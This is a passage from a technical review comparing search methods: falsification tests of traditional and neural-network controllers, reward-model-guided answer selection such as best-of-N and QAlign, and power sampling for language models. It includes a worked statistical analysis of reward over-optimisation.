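Rules about gears are difficult for annealing because the robustness doesn't change in small steps. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that it stayed at fixed levels such as 0.5, since the gear is always a whole number. While the robustness stays at one level, annealing is a random walk.

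### AI controllers under test in 2022

Neural networks have replaced traditional controllers in some of these systems. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark of nine systems from seven fields, including cruise control, lane keeping, a chemical reactor and a rocket landing. They trained controllers for each system by reinforcement learning and compared them with the traditional ones.

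They then tested four search methods, making 30 attempts per controller with up to 300 simulations each. S-TaLiRo ran annealing and SOAR, a stochastic search with adaptive restarts. Breach ran Nelder–Mead, which repeatedly replaces the worst of a small group of candidates, and CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the best ones. The table shows how many of the 30 attempts broke the main safety rule. It names each AI controller after its training algorithm.

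| Controller | Annealing (S-TaLiRo) | SOAR (S-TaLiRo) | Nelder–Mead (Breach) | CMA-ES (Breach) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, traditional | 2 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 16 |
| Fuel control, traditional | 9 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Fuel control, A2C | 0 | 0 | 30 | 4 |
| Lane keeping, traditional | 24 | 30 | 30 | 27 |

Song and colleagues concluded that no method was best in every case and that existing tools were not effective enough for AI controllers. Annealing failed on some controllers that other methods could break.

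But its acceptance rule may not be the reason. In some fuel-control tests, both S-TaLiRo methods succeeded and both Breach methods failed, while in others the reverse happened. Results also split by tool when Song and colleagues tested a fuel controller that chose at random between traditional and AI control every second. One Breach method broke it 29 times and the other 30 times, but the S-TaLiRo methods never did. Song and colleagues note that each tool uses its own techniques to improve performance. Nelder–Mead also needed only seven simulations on average to break the PPO fuel controller, which left it little time to search. Breach's choice of starting inputs may therefore have mattered more than the method.

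The experiment did not directly compare falsification with random search. Song and colleagues ran 100 random inputs on each controller beforehand and intended to use falsification only on systems that had passed. Passing 100 random tests is weak evidence that random search would have failed. On the traditional cruise control, annealing found two counterexamples in about 8,700 simulations. If random inputs succeeded at the same rate, 100 of them would find nothing 98% of the time. Even at CMA-ES's much higher rate of about one counterexample in 364 simulations, they would find nothing 76% of the time.

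### Annealing against random inputs

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for falsification tools, includes random search. Each tool makes ten attempts per rule, and each attempt can use up to 1,500 simulations. The organisers report how many attempts succeeded and how many simulations the successful ones needed on average. They also check the submitted counterexamples where their software allows it.

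The tool ATheNA uses simulated annealing on a weighted average of the robustness and a hint that its developers wrote for each rule after studying the system. For the speed limit, the hint favours high throttle and low braking. FReaK, the strongest tool in 2025, fits a simpler model to the simulations so far and calculates which input sequence would bring that model closest to breaking the rule. The table gives successes out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations.

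| Rule | Random inputs | ATheNA (annealing) | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (4.8) |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (7.6) | 10 (220.7) | 10 (2.1) |
| First gear lasts at least 2.5 s | 1 (923) | 4 (340.2) | 10 (8.7) |
| Fourth gear lasts at least 2.5 s | 3 (932) | 0 | 10 (2.4) |
| Low engine speed, early speed below 35 | 10 (74.4) | 10 (200.6) | 10 (7.4) |
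| Low engine speed, speed below 50 for 8 s | 10 (251.3) | 9 (191.8) | 10 (6.2) |
| Five cars keep their distance | 7 (338.1) | 10 (146.0) | 10 (110.5) |

On the speed-below-50 rule, counting ATheNA's failed attempt as 1,500 simulations raises its average to 323, so random inputs did better there too. Across 16 rules for the transmission and a line of cars following one another, random inputs did better on 12 and annealing on three, with one tie, even though annealing had the advantage of the hints. For the two gear rules in the table, the developers gave robustness a weight of zero, so only their hint guided the search.

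The results don't isolate the effect of accepting worse candidates. Teams could choose their own control points, the random search may have used a different encoding from ATheNA, and no entry combined ATheNA's objective with an elitist search. The engine-speed result does suggest why a local search can do worse than independent draws. About one random input in eight broke the engine-speed rule, so there was little need to search near earlier candidates.

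*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives similar new ATheNA results for the transmission. ATheNA again found no inputs that broke the speed limit, and it needed 179 simulations on average to break the engine-speed rule.

ForeSee's results were less stable. It averaged 57 simulations on the early-speed rule in 2025, fewer than the 74 for random inputs, but 108 in 2026. With only ten attempts per rule, differences of this size may be due to chance.

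The speed limit is hard to break with random search because almost every control point that matters has to be near an extreme. If six of the ten control points each had to be within the best 5% of their range, only one random plan in 64 million would succeed. An engineer could instead test the extremes first. Holding the throttle and brake each constant at either zero or full gives only four plans, and one of them breaks the limit.

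### A language model within 100 simulations

A language model can propose such a plan from the names of the inputs. LLM-Falsifier, the tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, sends a model the rule, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the results of the last ten simulations. Each result includes some of the output values, the critical time, and the values at that time. The model replies with one new plan, which the tool simulates.

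This search has no acceptance rule. The prompt lists the last ten plans in order, including the bad ones, and the model can build on any of them or start over. When the safety rule was a speed limit, the open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned that it needed high throttle and low braking, and its first plan exceeded the limit.

In the main tests, GPT-5 mini had ten attempts to break each of 21 rules, with up to 100 simulations per attempt. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ranked it against the ARCH-COMP 2025 tools, which had up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, and it came first or joint first on 14 rules. On six rules, its first plan broke the rule in all ten attempts.

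A fair comparison needs the same budget of 100 simulations. CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning tool in the 2026 competition, had that limit. For random inputs, we can estimate the share of attempts that would succeed within 100 simulations by applying the formula for independent draws to the competition results.

| Rule | Random inputs (estimated) | CRLFal | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | about 0% | 10 of 10 (30.7) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
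| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | over 99% | 10 of 10 (20.7) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
| First gear lasts at least 2.5 s | 1% | 10 of 10 (40.7) | 0 of 10 |
| Fourth gear lasts at least 2.5 s | 2% | 10 of 10 (23.3) | 0 of 10 |
| Low engine speed, early speed below 35 | 74% | 10 of 10 (33.8) | 10 of 10 (3.3) |
| Low engine speed, speed below 50 for 8 s | 33% | 10 of 10 (53.3) | 10 of 10 (4.7) |

The language model needed far fewer simulations when it succeeded, but CRLFal was more reliable. CRLFal rewards its program during each run for the steps that bring the system closer to breaking the rule, so it doesn't depend on one final score. CRLFal's inputs jumped between constant values, while the language model's changed smoothly, and this difference may have made the gear rules easier for CRLFal.

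The smaller budget also affects how the language model ranks against FReaK. On one difficult rule about the following cars, the language model succeeded in five of ten attempts and came third, while FReaK succeeded in all ten. But FReaK needed a median of 148 simulations, so at most five of its attempts could have succeeded within 100. On a rule for a neural network that controls a floating magnet, the language model succeeded in only one of ten attempts. FReaK always succeeded, using an average of two simulations, and random inputs would have succeeded about 93% of the time within 100.

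A separate test with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, shows how much the added information helped. The first prompt gave only numbered inputs and robustness scores.

| Information in the prompt | Speed below 120 | Low engine speed, speed below 50 | A rule for the following cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 9 of 10 (25.2) | 5 of 10 (60.2) | 10 of 10 (12.0) |
| Plus the rule and signal names | 10 of 10 (1.4) | 9 of 10 (50.7) | 5 of 10 (59.0) |
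| Plus output values | 10 of 10 (1.4) | 10 of 10 (14.2) | 4 of 10 (49.5) |
| Plus the critical time | 10 of 10 (1.2) | 10 of 10 (9.3) | 7 of 10 (29.0) |

The model needed only the names to break the speed limit, while the output values helped it most on the combined rule. On the third rule, it did best with scores alone, so more information didn't always help. No version of the prompt let it break the two gear rules in the earlier table.

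Some of the first-try successes are less impressive than they look. ATheNA's published hints suggest that extreme inputs work, or nearly work, on five of the six rules. A short list of extreme plans would therefore have been a useful baseline, but the study did not include one. The benchmarks and hints are public, so the models may also have been trained on them.

GPT-5 nano broke the sixth rule, another one for the magnet controller, on the first try in all ten attempts, even with the prompt that didn't mention the rule. But ATheNA and three other tools never broke it in the 2025 competition. Either an obvious first guess happens to work or the study tested an easier version of the rule. The study also lists random search as failing on this rule and three others, but Khandait and colleagues say the competition did not test random search on them.

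GLLMPro introduced language-model proposals to the 2026 competition. It prompts GPT-5 for up to eight plans at a time and discards invalid or repeated ones before simulating the rest. It has the full budget of 1,500 simulations, so its results aren't directly comparable with LLM-Falsifier's.

Counting only simulations also leaves out the language model's running time. GPT-5 mini averaged 82 seconds per step on the transmission rules. On the early-speed rule, it needed an average of 3.3 steps, or about four and a half minutes, while random search needed 74 simulations. The language model would save time only if each simulation took more than about four seconds.

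## Search against a learned reward: repeated revision or independent draws

Here the search is over a language model's answers to a prompt, and the score comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Because some of these predictions are wrong, the search can find a bad answer with a very high score, and a larger budget can make this more likely. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than a simulated car breaking its speed limit, which is a genuine failure of the simulated system. QAlign, a method that keeps revising one answer and sometimes accepts a lower score, beat best-of-N by a wide margin at 1,024 samples per question, but best-of-N had performed best at a smaller budget.

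### How an accurate reward model picks a bad answer

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer an annotator preferred. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins 95%. The training pairs mostly contain typical answers, so the scores of unusual answers can be very inaccurate.

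Suppose a language model answers a maths question correctly 10% of the time, and correct answers score 5. Another 0.1% of its answers are nonsense but score 9. The rest are wrong and score 0. The table shows what best-of-N returns.

| Draws | Correct answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 38 | 95% | 4% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 98% |

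This reward model puts 99.8% of random pairs in the right order. Extra draws help at first because they make it more likely that at least one answer is correct. After about 40 draws, further draws do more harm than good because they also make it more likely that one answer is nonsense. This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that a single answer with an anomalous score is enough to win best-of-N.

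Ordinary noise does less damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a score that equals an answer's true quality plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves with the same variance, an answer that scores four points above the mean is on average two points better than the mean answer, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. True quality falls only if the errors are worse than this, like the rare nonsense in the example.

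### How much search a reward model can support

Gao and colleagues measured the effect without human judges. A "gold" reward model with six billion parameters took the judges' place and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels, searched for answers with high proxy scores, and checked the results against the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain followed

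gain = d·(a − b·d), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Here a and b are fitted constants, and d² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000.

The decline is slow because d² grows only with the logarithm of N. If the gain peaks at 100 draws, then under the formula 56% of that peak gain remains at 60,000 draws. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The gold model is also a learned model, so scores from human judges might have declined differently.

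Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much search a given amount of preference data can support. In their idealised setting, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

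Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts. With p = 0.001, the bound stops rising at K = 6.4, which best-of-N reaches at about 1,600 draws. Ten times as much data would allow about ten times as many draws before the bound stops rising, but would raise the largest possible gain by only 17%. The bound describes the best case, so a real reward model may support far fewer draws. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

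*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also finds it in standard best-of-N, but reports steady improvement when answers unlike those the reward model was built for are scored more pessimistically.

Another remedy is to choose at random among the candidates, favouring those with higher scores. Like the Metropolis rule, this sometimes selects a worse-scoring candidate, but here it does so because the top score may be wrong. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this method on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per decision. A moderate amount of randomness gave better outcomes than always taking the top score, but no single setting was best on every measure.

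### One revision in QAlign

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, designed QAlign to sample answers from the distribution

π(y) ∝ p(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where p(y) is the language model's probability of writing answer y, r(y) is its reward score, and β is a fixed temperature. Wu and Hilton's search over inputs used a distribution of the same form. QAlign starts from an ordinary answer and repeats these steps:

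1. Pick a random position in the current answer y.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the language model write a new ending, which gives y′.
3. Score y′ with the reward model.
4. Accept y′ with probability min(1, R). Otherwise keep y.

The proposal comes from *QUEST* (2024), a paper on machine translation that also tested it on a toy summarisation task where the reward was known and depended only on length. Ordinary sampling rarely reached the high-reward answers, and the revisions came closest to the correct distribution.

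The acceptance ratio R follows from the Metropolis–Hastings rule:

R = π(y′)·q(y|y′) / (π(y)·q(y′|y)),

where q(y′|y) is the chance of proposing y′ from y. Call the kept text k, the old ending e and the new ending e′. The model's probability of the old answer is p(k)·p(e|k), and that of the new answer is p(k)·p(e′|k). If |y| is the length of y in tokens, each position has a 1/|y| chance of selection, so for the chosen position

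q(y′|y) = p(e′|k)/|y| and q(y|y′) = p(e|k)/|y′|.

Substituting these gives

R = [p(k)·p(e′|k)·exp(r(y′)/β)·p(e|k)/|y′|] / [p(k)·p(e|k)·exp(r(y)/β)·p(e′|k)/|y|].

All three model probabilities appear both above and below the line, so they cancel:

R = exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · |y|/|y′|.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the current answer has 120 tokens and a score of 2.0. The search picks position 61, so the model keeps the first 60 tokens and writes 90 new ones. The new answer has 150 tokens and scores 1.6. The reward part of the ratio is e^(−0.8), or 0.45, and the length part is 120/150, or 0.8. The search therefore accepts the lower-scoring answer with probability 0.45 × 0.8, or 0.36.

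This holds even if the model is a million times more likely to write the old ending than the new one. The target distribution then favours the old answer by a factor of a million, but the proposal also produces it a million times as often, so the two factors cancel. The length factor remains because any given position is less likely to be chosen in a longer answer. It can even cause the search to reject a small improvement. If the new answer scored 2.05, R would be 0.88.

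Because the probabilities cancel, QAlign needs only a language model that can continue a text and a reward model that can score the result. It could therefore run on a commercial model whose parameters and token probabilities are private, though Faria and Smith tested only open models.

They set β so that the search accepted about half its revisions on 128 samples from a set of school maths problems, which gave β = 1 for one reward model and 0.5 for another. Tuning by acceptance rate fits the temperature to the scale of the scores, which the printed settings of the text attack BESA don't do. But it can't test whether the scores are reliable. In the maths example, nonsense makes up 34% of the target distribution at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.5.

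### Voting on the samples

QAlign takes a vote among the answers it samples instead of returning the one with the highest score. In the maths example at β = 1, a long run would almost certainly visit some nonsense that outscores the correct answer, but 62% of the samples would be correct, so the vote would give the right answer. Running the search for longer brings the samples closer to this fixed distribution, whereas more draws push best-of-N further towards extreme scores.

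Faria and Smith estimate the β at which QAlign's typical reward matches best-of-N's. If rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the matching β is 0.52 for 32 draws, 0.32 for 1,024 and 0.28 for 4,096. Adding draws to best-of-N is roughly like lowering QAlign's temperature, β. The approximation matches the typical reward but not the spread of rewards.

For questions with a definite answer, QAlign returns the most common answer among its samples. For open-ended tasks, it returns the sample whose wording overlaps most, on average, with the others. Plain majority voting chooses its output the same way, but it uses independent draws and ignores the reward. Weighted majority voting also uses independent draws but weights each one by exp(r/β).

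With unlimited samples, weighted voting and QAlign would choose the same answer because they represent the same distribution. Comparing them therefore tests whether revising answers uses a limited budget better than drawing new ones. Independent draws are at a disadvantage if high-scoring answers are rare, since a few such answers can dominate the vote. At β = 0.5, an answer that scores three points above the rest counts as much as 403 of the others.

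Revising answers assumes that the start of a good answer is worth keeping, which is a form of the smoothness assumption. This is plausible for a maths solution with a correct first step and a mistake near the end. If the mistake comes early, most revisions keep it.

### QAlign's results

In the first experiment, Faria and Smith used Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, with a reward model trained specifically on maths. Each method generated 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, QAlign's error rate fell steadily as the budget grew, while majority voting soon stopped improving. Best-of-N had a lower error rate than QAlign for part of the range, but then best-of-N's error rate began to rise.

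They also tested QAlign on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant clauses. The reward model was less reliable there, and QAlign needed a large budget just to match majority voting, which doesn't use a reward model.

The second experiment used Tülu 3 8B, another open model, with a general reward model. The table gives accuracy with 1,024 samples per question. The last column shows results for a language model that had been trained on preference data with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

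| Test | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Weighted voting | QAlign | Majority voting after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
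| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign did best on all five tests of the methods using the same language model. Its average lead over weighted voting was 7.9 points, but more than half of that came from IFEval, where weighted voting did unusually badly. On the other four tests, the average lead was 3.3 points. This is moderate evidence that revising answers helps. The study did not include a chain that rewrote the whole answer each time, which would have isolated the value of keeping the beginning.

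The DPO model did slightly better on three tests, and most of QAlign's average lead over it came from TruthfulQA. QAlign avoids DPO's training run, which used 271,000 preference pairs, but it must search again for every question.

The comparison with best-of-N is less informative. Faria and Smith report that best-of-N's error rate began to rise at a smaller budget in this experiment than in the first, so the table shows the error rate after it had started to rise. The results show that best-of-N is a poor way to use 1,024 samples with this reward model, but they don't show how QAlign compares with best-of-N when a user stops at the N with the lowest error.

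### When best-of-N is optimal

Sriraman and Block (2026) make the strongest case for best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure the win rate, which is the chance that the selected answer is better than an ordinary answer from the same model, counting ties as half. They measure the reward model's error, ε, as the share of random pairs it puts in the wrong order. In the maths example, ε is 0.2%.

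They compare best-of-N with any other way of answering, such as an ideal model, and prove that its win rate falls short by at most about

N·ε·ln(1/ε) + E(N/ln(1/ε)).

The first term covers over-optimisation and grows with N. In the second term, E(M) is the part of the ideal model's probability that exceeds M times the ordinary model's. The second term shrinks as N grows, because more draws make it easier to find the ideal model's answers, so the best N balances the two terms. Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no method with the same access can do better by more than a logarithmic factor.

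The result has several conditions:

- The user has to choose N well, which depends on the reward model's error and on how often the language model writes good answers.
- The reward model has to be accurate on pairs of the model's own typical answers.
- The opponent in the win rate is the same language model. A different opponent is possible if none of its answers is much more likely than under that model, but the guarantee gets weaker as this ratio grows.
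- Every competing method has to draw complete answers independently.

QAlign doesn't meet the last condition, because each revision depends on the answer before it. The proof therefore doesn't show whether tuned best-of-N is as good as QAlign. Sriraman and Block leave such adaptive methods to future work.

Their conclusion seems to contradict *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), which Block also co-wrote. That paper measures expected reward, the average quality of the selected answers, and finds best-of-N suboptimal. It assumes that the reward scores have a small mean squared error, but this average can be small even when a few rare answers have large errors. For example, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 allows an error of a full point on 1% of answers, and 300 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. The paper proves that the loss from such errors can grow in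 proportion to √N, and it proposes a more complicated selection method that limits this loss.

Rare errors affect the win rate less than the average score because a terrible answer counts as only one loss, however bad it is. If a method gives an answer one point better than usual 99% of the time and 1,000 points worse the other 1%, its win rate is 99%, but its answers average about nine points worse than usual.

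The best N also depends on the measure. In the maths example, the win rate peaks at 91% with 38 draws. If a correct answer scores 1 point and nonsense scores −20, expected reward peaks at 15 draws. If nonsense scores −100, a single draw is best. A user who cares about rare but serious failures should therefore not set N by win rate alone.

For questions that are simply right or wrong, as in most of QAlign's tests, the two measures are equivalent, and the earlier paper also found tuned best-of-N optimal. According to Sriraman and Block, tuned best-of-N also mostly outperformed the more complicated method in practice, in either quality or the number of samples needed. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from what the two papers measure and what they assume about the reward model's errors. They agree that too many draws lead to over-optimisation.

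Sriraman and Block suggest fixing this by drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M. In the maths example, M = 20, so the method picks from the top 5%. With 1,000 draws, it returns a correct answer about 98% of the time and nonsense 2%, whereas best-of-N returns nonsense 63% of the time. More draws do no harm, but the user still has to choose M. With M = 1,000, the method would return the best of the 1,000 draws, just as best-of-N does.

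### Parallel draws and sequential revisions

QAlign generates about half as many tokens per sample as best-of-N because on average it keeps half of the current answer. For 1,024 answers of 300 tokens each, best-of-N generates about 307,000 tokens and QAlign about 154,000. QAlign can also reuse earlier computation for the text it keeps.

Repeated revision has a much longer wait, though, because each revision has to finish before the next can start. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of 1,024 answers takes about 26 minutes. Best-of-N takes about three seconds, plus scoring time, if there is enough hardware to generate all the answers at once.

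Splitting the budget into 32 parallel chains of 32 answers would cut QAlign's wait to about 50 seconds, but each chain would have few chances to move away from its starting answer. If that answer has a mistake at token 30 of 300, only one revision in ten starts early enough to remove it. If the search accepts half of those revisions, a chain has about a 20% chance of never replacing the faulty passage.

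*Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with long answers about images: such chains often explore slowly, reject many computationally demanding revisions and increase the waiting time. The paper's method builds the answer one reasoning step at a time and revises only the latest two steps. Each revision therefore takes less computation, but the method can't correct mistakes in earlier steps.

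A search can also alternate between parallel and sequential work. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes AISP, which generates 32 answers at once by adding random noise to the language model's last internal activations. It then shifts the noise towards the patterns that produced high rewards and repeats the process for 32 rounds. AISP returns the highest-scoring answer, so it lacks the protection that voting gives QAlign.

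With 1,024 samples each, AISP had a higher average reward than standard best-of-N in all 12 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model. It was behind in the early rounds and overtook best-of-N later, so a small budget would have favoured independent draws. When GPT-4 compared the answers, it preferred AISP's more often in nine combinations and best-of-N's in one, with two ties. Some of these differences were only a point or two, which could easily be chance with three trials of 100 pairs each.

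Kanai and colleagues reduced the time added by working in rounds by processing several prompts together. With four prompts and eight answers per prompt in each round, AISP took 9.35 seconds per prompt, compared with 6.83 for best-of-N with 32 draws. Grouping prompts of similar length cut this to 7.38 seconds, 8% more than best-of-N. Batching works well for a large collection of prompts, but someone waiting for one answer gains less because all four prompts in a group finish together after about 30 seconds.

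## Search for a language model's most probable answers

QAlign needs a reward model to score each answer, but a search can instead use the language model's own probability for the whole answer as the score. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, combined this score with Metropolis–Hastings and raised a small model's accuracy on competition maths from 50% to 75% without training it. According to a 2026 critique, such a search almost never accepts a less probable answer, so it works like greedy hill climbing. Newer samplers have done better with the same amount of generated text, mostly by changing the proposals or running several linked searches.

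### Raising a whole answer to a power

If a language model writes answer x with probability p(x), the power distribution gives that answer a weight of

p(x)^α.

At α = 1, this is ordinary sampling. At α = 4, an answer twice as probable as another gets 16 times its weight, and as α grows further, nearly all the weight goes to the most probable answer. The distribution has the same form as QAlign's target, with ln p(x) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). The method relies on probable answers being correct more often than improbable ones.

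Low-temperature sampling also favours probable text, but it works on one token at a time. It raises the probability of each possible next token to the power α, rescales the results to add up to 1 and draws a token. Karan and Du use a two-token example to show that this gives a different distribution from applying the power to whole answers. In a similar example, a model starts a problem with method A 40% of the time and method B 60% of the time. Method A has one possible ending, and method B has two equally likely ones. The table shows the results for α = 4.

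| Answer | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| Method B, first ending | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| Method B, second ending | 30% | 42% | 19% |

Method A gives the most probable complete answer, but low-temperature sampling makes that answer rarer. At the first step, low-temperature sampling compares method A's 40% with the alternative's 60%, and it ignores the later split of that 60% into two answers of 30% each. The power distribution compares the probabilities of complete answers, 40% against 30% and 30%, so it makes method A's answer more common.

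### Building an answer in blocks

Drawing directly from the power distribution would require adding up p(x)^α over every possible answer. Metropolis–Hastings avoids this because it needs only the ratio between two answers. Karan and Du build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a limit of 3,072:

1. Write the next block at a temperature of 1/α, which is 0.25 in the main tests.
2. Make ten revisions in the same way as QAlign, each running from a random position to the end of the current block.
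3. Go on to the next block.

A revision can start in any earlier block, so the search can still change its opening moves late in the answer.

Karan and Du estimate that the search generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on the maths problems, where answers averaged 679 tokens. Their formula assumes a large number of blocks, but adding up the four stages of a 679-token answer gives about 13.5 times. The total grows with the square of the answer's length, so by their formula a full 3,072-token answer would take 40 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

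### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared the search with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model for correct answers during training. They trained the GRPO models on maths problems from the same collection as MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems. They also tested on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini.

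| Method | MATH500, Qwen | HumanEval, Qwen | GPQA, Qwen | MATH500, Phi | HumanEval, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 40.0 | 21.3 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 50.8 | 73.2 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 40.6 | 13.4 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen gained on the maths test. Power sampling came close to GRPO on that test and did slightly better on programming, where its lead of 3.6 points is only six problems. With Phi, power sampling led GRPO by 60 points, but this is weak evidence for the search because GRPO training made Phi worse at programming.

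The first few revisions helped most. Two revisions per block raised accuracy on the maths test by 3 to 4 points compared with none. Going from two to ten used five times as many revision tokens and added at most another 3 to 4 points, and revisions beyond ten made little difference. The main comparison did not include best-of-N, so it can't show whether revising an answer was better than drawing several and keeping the most probable one.

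### Why long revisions are hard to accept

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) point out in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that rewriting a whole block can change an answer's log-probability by tens of nats (natural-log units). An answer whose log-probability is 10 nats lower is e^10, or about 22,000, times less probable.

Suppose the proposals come from the model itself at its normal temperature. In QAlign's acceptance ratio, the model's probabilities cancelled completely. Here the target contains p(x) to the power α and the proposal cancels only one factor of it, which leaves

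(p(new answer)/p(old answer))^(α − 1).

At α = 4, the rule accepts a loss of 10 nats with probability e^(−30), or about 10⁻¹³. This is the Metropolis rule with the log-probability as the objective and a temperature of 1/3, which is far too low for losses of this size (the text attack BESA had a temperature that was too high). Lowering α to 2 raises the probability to about 1 in 22,000, but a search with a few dozen revisions would still almost never accept such a loss. The search therefore behaves like greedy hill climbing at either value of α.

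The problem gets worse as the revised ending gets longer, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If each token's log-probability varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the totals for two 10-token endings typically differ by about 2 nats, and those for two 400-token endings by about 14. So the smoothness assumption fails for long revisions, even though the old and new answers start with the same text.

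However, Karan and Du's proposals run at a temperature of 1/α, so the figure of 10⁻¹³ doesn't apply to their sampler. With those proposals, the probabilities of the chosen tokens cancel completely. What remains depends on how uncertain the model was at each step. If Z is the sum of p(v)^α over all possible next tokens v, the acceptance ratio is

(product of Z along the new ending) / (product of Z along the old ending).

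Z is 1 when one token has all the probability and 1/8 when two tokens have half each (at α = 4). In the earlier example, the search accepts a move from method A to method B one time in eight and always accepts the reverse. This correction raises method A's share from 16% under low-temperature sampling to the correct 61%.

The acceptance rate can still fall sharply under this rule. If the new ending contains five more choices between equally likely options than the old one, the search accepts it only about once in 33,000 trials. The drop depends on the model's uncertainty as it generates the answer, rather than directly on the answer's total probability.

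### Diagnostics for Metropolis–Hastings

Talwar and colleagues ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler for 400 steps at several values of α. They compared its decisions with those of a greedy climber, which is the same sampler without the correction for uneven proposals. As α rose, this correction mattered less, and the sampler accepted new text almost entirely according to its log-probability. The chains also changed less and stayed among highly probable answers. Talwar and colleagues conclude that Karan and Du's gains come from finding probable answers, not from sampling the power distribution accurately.

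The lack of movement is ambiguous, because a chain that had correctly converged on a few very probable answers would also change little. Starting chains from very different answers and checking whether they reached the same ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

It is also unclear how far the comparison with the greedy climber applies to Karan and Du's settings. At a proposal temperature of 1/α, the correction exactly cancels the answer's log-probability, so the correction can't be negligible. The search might still look greedy, because more probable endings tend to contain fewer uncertain steps. Talwar and colleagues' accuracy results don't settle this, because they include neither the Metropolis–Hastings sampler nor the greedy climber.

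### Diagnostics for sequential Monte Carlo

Talwar and colleagues have stronger evidence for sequential Monte Carlo, which extends a population of partial answers in parallel instead of revising finished text. It weights each partial answer, and from time to time copies those with high weights and drops the rest. They tested Power-SMC, a version by Azizi and colleagues (2026) that is designed to sample from the power distribution.

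With 64 partial answers and α = 4, a few soon had nearly all the weight. Within 64 tokens of each round of copying, the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative) fell from 64 to about 8. By the end, all the answers descended from six different beginnings. The final answers had almost the same log-probability whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4, which would not happen if the method sampled the power distribution accurately.

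Talwar and colleagues then replaced the weights with a simpler rule. Their variant of best-of-N samples 16 answers at low temperature. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable partial answers and copies them until there are 16 again. They also tested ordinary best-of-N, which completes every answer before choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

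| Method | MATH500, Qwen base | MATH500, Qwen instruct | MATH500, Phi | GPQA, Qwen base | GPQA, Qwen instruct | GPQA, Phi |
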